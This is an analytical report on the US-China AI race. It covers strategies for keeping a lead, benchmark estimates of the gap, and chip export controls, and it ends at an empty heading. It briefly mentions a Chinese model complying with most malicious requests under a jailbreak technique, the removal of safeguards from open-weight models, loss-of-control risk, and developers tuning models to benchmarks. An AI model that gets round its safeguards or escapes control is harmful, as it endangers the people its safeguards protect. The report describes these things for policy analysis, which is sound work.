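# Whether a leading Western power can keep its AI lead, deploy AI safely and enforce norms

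## The claim and its three parts

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and many Western officials and company heads believe that whichever country leads will set the rules for everyone else. They therefore argue that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China, use the time this gives them to deploy AI carefully, and use their advantage to hold other countries to rules of conduct. Whether this strategy would work is a factual question, separate from whether a Western lead is a good thing.

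### Models, chips and who the "leader" is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. To train one, engineers pass enormous amounts of text, images and code through a neural network while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until it responds well. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, so a country short of chips must divide them between serving customers and training the next model.

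American companies design the best of these chips, and allied firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply much of the manufacturing and machinery. The US government uses that position to impose export controls, which legally limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad.

A follower can also learn from finished models. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter them, including to remove their safeguards. If a company keeps its weights private, a rival can still try distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training a new model on the answers.

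In this report, "the lead" means the time by which China's best model trails America's. If an American company has a model in January and a Chinese company first matches it in July, the lead is six months.

The leader consists of a government and several companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete with each other for customers. The government decides which chips may leave the country, while the companies mostly decide when a model is ready. They may not share a plan, and in September 2026 they disagreed publicly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, and President Trump played down such calls the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

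### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) is the fullest statement of the strategy. The company expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028, and the paper describes two ways the world might look by then.

In the good scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls. Smugglers struggle to get chips into China, Chinese companies can no longer rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and China's chipmakers remain years behind. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, partners join the winning side, and Washington gains leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation on AI governance and trade.

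In the bad scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. China still makes too few chips of its own, but its companies have come within a few months of the frontier by smuggling chips, renting computing power and distilling other companies' models. Beijing has pushed AI into its economy and army faster than the United States has, and its hackers have gained additional access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI from their data centres across poorer markets.

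The good scenario depends on a compounding process in which more compute allows more experiments, and more experiments turn up better training methods. As models do more of the research, the company with the most compute can also use the most AI labor to build its next model. Anthropic infers that an advantage in chips can become a lasting advantage in AI, and asks for three policies: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation and other Chinese use of American models, and support for American AI exports.

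The lead of 12 to 24 months is a target. Anthropic puts the current lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain, so on the company's own figures the world of May 2026 looked more like the bad scenario than the good one, at least on model intelligence. The paper also leaves out some obvious scenarios that a sceptic would want to hear about. In one, the United States is two years ahead but still deploys AI recklessly. In another, it tightens every control and China still catches up.

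The link between a lead and careful deployment is weaker than it may seem. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, private firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a big lead over China would make companies careful. An American company two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory may still be only six weeks ahead of an American rival, and it could feel the same pressure to rush because its customers notice that smaller gap.

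Another argument concerns which country leads. Anthropic cites a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. It also says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. If those numbers are representative, they are a reason to prefer that American companies reach dangerous capabilities first, but they don't show whether an American company would slow down once it did.

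Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the three policies. It sells frontier models, and each policy would hurt its Chinese competitors, protect its products from copying or help it sell abroad. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in its coverage of an earlier Amodei essay that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compared the company's position to religious dogma, citing among other things an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence. The paper offers some support for that complaint. Anthropic takes Chinese executives' statements that they are short of chips as confirmation that the controls work, but when Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile, it suggests that they are probably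 trying to influence American policy. Both groups have reasons to say what they do. The company's interest and its uneven treatment of evidence are good reasons to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't make the strategy wrong.

### The "entente" and an early objection

The idea appeared before the paper in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which called it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips to gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". It would then use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until its adversaries found it better to give up competing. At best, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracies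 had the upper hand. Amodei called this his current guess and said it would be very difficult to achieve.

Careful deployment has no role in that passage. The advantage is for deterrence and bargaining.

The Trump administration adopted the commercial side of the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Anthropic quotes on promoting exports of the "American AI technology stack", roughly the chips, models and software sold together. The safety side became firmer in June 2026, when Amodei called for binding domestic rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified third parties would test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block the release of a model that failed. He also kept the coalition, whose members would share chips among themselves, deny them to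 adversaries, and admit any country prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain this position, since a company that only wanted to sell more would be unlikely to ask for a regulator that could block its next product.

The physicist Max Tegmark had attacked the entente almost as soon as it was named. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argued that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he called a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes. He considered the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, a suicide race because he judged that engineers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how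 to control it.

His alternative was "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Each country would adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, and developers would hold off on AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees. The United States and China would later harmonise their rules and press the rest of the world to follow.

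The value of a lead depends largely on whether the race has a finish line. Anthropic says it doesn't, and describes an ongoing contest that neither side conclusively wins. If that is right, a lead of months is useful because a company can find and fix problems as they appear. If Tegmark is right, a lead of 12 or even 24 months helps only if researchers can solve the control problem in that time, which he thought highly unlikely. His own plan also has a weakness, because it needs both governments to conclude, more or less independently, that uncontrolled AGI is too dangerous to build. A government that thinks control is achievable, or that the other side is cheating, has no such reason to wait.

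### The argument as premises

Stripped of its scenarios, the strategy comes to three claims about the world, each of which could turn out false.

1. **The lead can be kept.** The United States can stay far enough ahead, for long enough, to do something with the time. Evidence in favour would be a gap that holds or widens over several generations of models, especially if it widens after Washington tightens controls. Evidence against would be a gap that shrinks in spite of the controls, or one that survives only while American companies release models as fast as they possibly can. A single impressive model on either side shows very little.

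2. **The leader will use the lead for safety.** Here the telling observation is a company that delays or restricts a model because tests found a danger, and accepts the loss of business. Better still would be a pattern in which companies take more care when China is further behind, or a government that passes binding rules because it feels secure. What would count against the premise is American companies cutting tests short to beat one another while China trails far behind, or a government that is comfortably ahead and still cites the race as its reason not to regulate. Delays alone are weak evidence, since companies postpone products for all sorts of reasons.

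3. **The lead yields enforceable norms.** A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not anyone has written it into law. Enforcement means imposing costs on a party that breaks it, or withholding benefits until that party complies. The premise gains support if China accepts a limit that it would otherwise have refused, if others can check that it complies, and if a breach costs it something. It loses support if China signs only statements that bind nobody, or answers pressure by building its own chips and its own circle of partners. Widespread use of American AI in third countries would spread American standards among the users, but it wouldn't by itself constrain Beijing.

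The strategy requires all three at once. Keeping a lead until 2028 is no use if the first serious safety delay then erases it, and neither is a promise from Beijing that lapses once Chinese companies catch up.

### Where the premises conflict

According to Semafor's summary of his January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Sometimes they can do both, but this depends on the size of their lead. If American companies stopped training new models for six months to work on safety while Chinese companies kept their pace, an 18-month American lead would shrink to 12 months, but a four-month lead would disappear and leave China two months ahead.

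Delaying a model's release sets a company back less than pausing training. The company can test one model while it trains the next, and outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so some caution may protect the lead. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, which can find and chain software vulnerabilities on its own, only to selected partners. But holding models back slows adoption, and Anthropic warns that China could overcome a deficit in model intelligence by putting slightly weaker systems to work faster. It also slows research if the company keeps a model from its own engineers, because the model then can't help them develop its successors.

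The other conflict is between denying China chips and asking for its cooperation. Anthropic holds that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large advantage, because a country that is behind has more to gain from a deal. Beijing describes the same policy as containment. The Los Angeles Times reported that, after Amodei's September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In response to an American accusation that Chinese developers had maliciously distilled American models, the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common practice and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

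This position was not new. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance warned other countries against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes", and Guo replied that China opposed drawing ideological lines and overstretching the concept of national security, according to NewsDrum's *China slams Vance's 'authoritarian regimes' jibe on accessing AI*. He said Beijing wanted AI to be open-source and more widely accessible.

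These are official talking points, and China has an obvious interest in cheaper access to American technology. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies themselves seem to be moving away from openness and keeping their best models proprietary. But Beijing doesn't reject all rules. Xi Jinping has called for a global AI governance framework, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, as the Los Angeles Times also reported. The dispute is over who writes the rules and whether China must accept second place to get them. Amodei has written that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines. A Chinese official who believes him has good reason to refuse a deal that would make the gap permanent.

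Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing's question is what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants help on frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute. The natural offer is chips in return for limits that inspectors can check. But the US lead comes from chips, so each one Washington trades also helps China catch up. If Washington will never trade any, China gains no chips by complying.

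## How large the American lead is

Whether the United States can keep its lead depends partly on how big the lead is. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about eight months. Some of this disagreement is about the models themselves, but much of it is because people measure different things and call them all "the gap".

### Looking back and looking forward

So far, "lead" has meant the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader had what the follower has today. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has today.

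If a Chinese company in July matches an American model from January, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps both turn out to be six months. But the forward-looking gap can only be forecast until the company catches up, because it depends on how many chips the company gets, whom it hires and how much its existing models speed up the work.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both gaps for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3's estimated score fell between those of two American models released in February and March, so the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, was far stronger than either, but it didn't affect this figure, which depends only on when American models reached Kimi K3's level.

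To estimate when China might match Mythos Preview, scaling01 extended the trend line of Chinese scores. The line reaches Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese company, reach that level after about nine months. These numbers are rough because scaling01 had to estimate the scores of both Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview, and because trend lines don't account for a future change in chip controls. A company deciding how long it can pause still needs a forward-looking estimate.

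### What the main tests found

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so AI models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

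For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the last time the best American model scored no higher on Epoch's index, treating scores within one point as equal. In data up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. The top model on the index was American throughout the period studied.

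Counted this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. Headlines about China catching up tend to follow such releases, when the gap is smallest.

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

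A US agency might be tempted to choose tests that Chinese models fail. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which gives some protection against this. Its next result was also less favorable to the United States. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a gap of six months.

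*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On the networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though the institute considers this weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

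UK AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In separate tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the four-month figure doesn't depend on one laboratory's choice of tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together a week after its announcement. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, but the institutes didn't convert its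 results into an estimate of the American lead in months.

### Why the same models can look level

Others concluded from Kimi K3 that the race was tied. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

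The front-end ranking came from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 compared American and Chinese models using Arena's general ranking. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Index put the best American model at 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model at 1,464, a gap of 2.7%.

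The 2.7% gap means very little because Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which only differences matter. A 39-point difference means voters would choose the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no vote would change, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. Converting the percentage into months would also require knowing how fast the ratings rise.

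Votes also understate real differences between models, because most of what people ask a chatbot is not very hard. If two models can both write a decent email, voters choose between their styles. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by 5 Arena points, a gap at which voters would pick either model about equally often. On Epoch's index, China was never less than four months behind in that period.

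Benchmarks have a similar problem once models become too good for them, which researchers call saturation. In CAISI's formula, a model whose ability is three units above a task's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time. A model four units above succeeds 98% of the time. The second model's odds of success are almost three times as high, but its score is only three points better. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two American models, in percent, show both easy and hard tests:

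| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (advanced high-school mathematics) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

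The three models score about the same on the first two rows, but on the last two the American models are roughly twice as good or better. Bloomberg Businessweek also had difficulty telling models apart when it asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most scored 100% for working functions, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), so the test separated them mainly by price.

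Companies also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about level with two-month-old American models, but CAISI put it eight months behind. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of them tested vision or "agentic" work (tasks a model carries out in many steps), and none tested hacking or serious mathematics.

Developers probably both choose favourable tests and train their models to do well on them. In issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark wrote that Kimi K3 had "some brittleness which smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", or tuning to the tests (Clark, 2026), though as a co-founder of Anthropic he is not a neutral judge. Better evidence comes from PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that nobody can train on it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it did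 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

### Eight points: seven months or four?

The estimated lead can depend on the index. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Estimates based on the same index can also differ. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points between January and late May 2026. That gap approximates the one between China and the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the top American ones are closed. Epoch AI also found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take 6.9 months, but Epoch reported a gap of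 four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the index to see how much the scores might vary by chance. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is very probably worse can still count. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Under the 5% rule, less certain scores also make the gap shorter, even if no model has improved.

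The remaining month or so probably comes from the uneven pace of releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, and the American frontier was then at 157.7. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about five months of progress.

Another way to measure the lag is to match releases. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and American models stayed at about that level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, in mid-November. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind counting from the last day before Gemini 3 Pro's release, as Epoch does, and more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release.

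The second count better measures how long Americans had a capability before the Chinese did. CAISI counts this way when it compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, which may partly explain why its figure is higher than Epoch's.

### What public scores leave out

All these measurements start from release dates, but companies use their models before they release them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release. If American companies hold models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is two months longer than release dates suggest. Nobody outside the companies knows the true delays, and Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Epoch nevertheless lists unreleased models among its reasons for thinking that its open-versus-closed estimate is too low. Companies already use some of this hidden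 lead to test their models, so not all of it is spare time.

An average also hides differences between skills. scaling01 judged Kimi K3 comparable to the American frontier in coding, and found it level with Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. In advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Even "coding" is too broad a category, as GLM-5.2's poor PortBench score shows. For the risk that criminals will get a powerful hacking tool, GLM-5.2's four-month gap in cyber matters more than its six-month overall gap.

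Some errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. UK AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. These errors seem smaller than the ones that make Chinese models look better, but nobody has measured them all on the same scale.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, with six as his median guess, and added that "the months are denser now". If progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same length in months can still be a growing lead in ability. Seven months of progress is about 8 ECI points at 14 points a year, but only 3.5 at 6 points a year, Epoch's rate for models not trained to reason step by step.

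### Where the lead stood in late 2026

Reports from late 2026 mostly put the gap at six to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. Heffernan attributes the same figure to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that analysed Epoch's index, so the two figures probably aren't independent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the difference at "around 3 percent", the lowest on record.

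It is hard to say whether the lead is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than in 2025. But Epoch found that the gap between open and closed models grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that Americans keep describing China as "catching up" even though the ECI consistently shows it behind. She thinks they are treating other things, such as China's electricity supply and the popularity of its open models, as evidence about the frontier.

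The latest warning, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026), projects that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as their developers contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Even a nine-month lead would be well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

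## Chips, computing power and export controls

If Chinese models fall further behind, a shortage of chips will probably be the main reason. Developers have improved their models largely by training them with more compute. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the amount used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Companies also need compute to run experiments and serve customers. Governments can control compute more easily than most other things a laboratory needs, because chips have to cross borders and very few companies can make the best ones. Training methods are harder to control because they spread to anyone who reads about them.

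### Who has the compute

The broadest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate draws on customs records and domestic production figures.

The true ratio could be smaller. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, because little information about them is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which looked at large computing clusters rather than chip shipments, put the US share at about 75% and China's at 15% in April 2025. China's 10% also counts chips by location, so it leaves out any that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as in Malaysia.

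The gap in computing power between the largest American and Chinese sites is wider than the gap between the two countries' totals. Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

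These shares can change quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, roughly half of all the capacity ever sold is less than nine months old. If a country got no new chips for 18 months, its share of the world's stock would fall by about three-quarters.

A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projected that China would spend about $220 billion on AI in 2026 and the United States $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. The Chinese total consists of $160 billion of capital spending and $60 billion for training and running models. The team offered its ratio of one to four as a correction to the usual comparison of big technology companies' capital spending, which puts China at one-eighth of the American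 level. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* gives the United States a twelvefold lead in private investment, but that figure excludes Chinese state money, such as a new venture capital fund worth around $138 billion.

A dollar also buys less computing power if a company has to spend it on Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026 delivers about 30% as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, assuming the Huawei chip costs about $20,000. And Chinese companies have less income to spend. The country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

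### From design to memory

Making an AI chip involves designing it, printing the design onto silicon with lithography machines, and then attaching fast memory. American or allied companies lead at every step, though China is much closer on some than on others.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, whose Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. At 8-bit precision, the Ascend is about half as fast as Nvidia's older H100. Part of this gap comes from Chinese factories rather than Huawei's engineers, who are good at building large systems. Huawei already connects 384 chips into one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and plans to connect 8,192. But in a network that big, distant chips share congested links, so the software must keep the heaviest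 traffic between neighbouring chips.

Huawei's software isn't yet good enough to train a model like DeepSeek's R2. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to using Nvidia chips.

China is furthest behind in lithography. A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer features. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, the shortest wavelength in commercial use, and export controls keep these machines out of China. Chinese factories must use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030.

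The lack of these machines holds back fabrication too. Taiwan's TSMC can fit about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre on the process it uses to make Nvidia's newest generation of chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit 113 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030, and Nvidia plans to double that advantage in 2028 by stacking two layers of circuits. Huawei doesn't plan to stack circuits in its AI chips until 2030.

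SMIC also seems to produce more defective chips. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a flaw, and Huawei cut the size of each piece from about 665 to 400 square millimetres when it came to rely on SMIC for the Ascend 950. Many of the larger pieces in the previous model had reportedly come from TSMC.

Memory is the tightest limit in 2026. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the best ones sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can supply it very fast. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are the main producers. China's CXMT has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimated where Huawei would find the memory for its 2026 chips:

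| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory, and half must use slower memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, where slow memory does less harm, and reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the chips that generate the answer.

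Huawei makes about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is far larger, with Huawei's chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. These figures leave out Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, as well as the chips Google designs for itself, so they don't fully compare the two countries.

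Huawei's prospects are no better. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year would raise that figure to 11%. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. These forecasts could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but a large gap would remain. A Chinese breakthrough in lithography before 2030 would change the forecasts more.

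### Four years of controls

The US government has changed its chip export rules almost every year since 2022, both tightening and loosening them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, requiring licences to send advanced chips, and equipment for making them, anywhere in China. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. These chips made up about 15% of its sales while exporting them was legal, according to Epoch AI.

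In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the limits on chips. Separate rules covered chipmaking equipment and added companies to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. Nvidia then designed a still weaker chip, the H20, and sold it in China from about February 2024.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and Washington also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By then, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei made much of its 2025 output with parts that the controls came too late to block.

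In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers to regulate access to AI chips worldwide and also controlled exports of model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to large clusters of chips. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

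Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let them resume in a bargain over Chinese supplies of rare earths. But Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* noted. Beijing then closed the market itself, and by October Chinese customs officers were inspecting shipments to make sure that Chinese AI companies weren't ordering H20s, according to Trivium China's *Beijing stops foreign chips at the border* (2025).

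In December 2025 the Trump administration went further and approved sales of the H200, which McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever cleared for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but now they would judge each application on its merits. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and Chinese buyers must screen remote users of the chips.

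According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for China by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval. Later that month, its chief executive said production would restart. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful shipments as "highly uncertain". An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the 250,000 chips would provide more than a quarter as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

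The latest rule, from November 2026, covers chips that never enter China. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know gives Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, though American-owned buyers there only have to be reported to the government. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes chip factories check more carefully whose designs they are producing.

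As of December 2026, China can't legally buy Nvidia's current Blackwell chips or the best chipmaking machines. It can buy H200s under licence if both governments agree. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the effect of the November rule won't be clear for some time.

### Smuggled and rented chips

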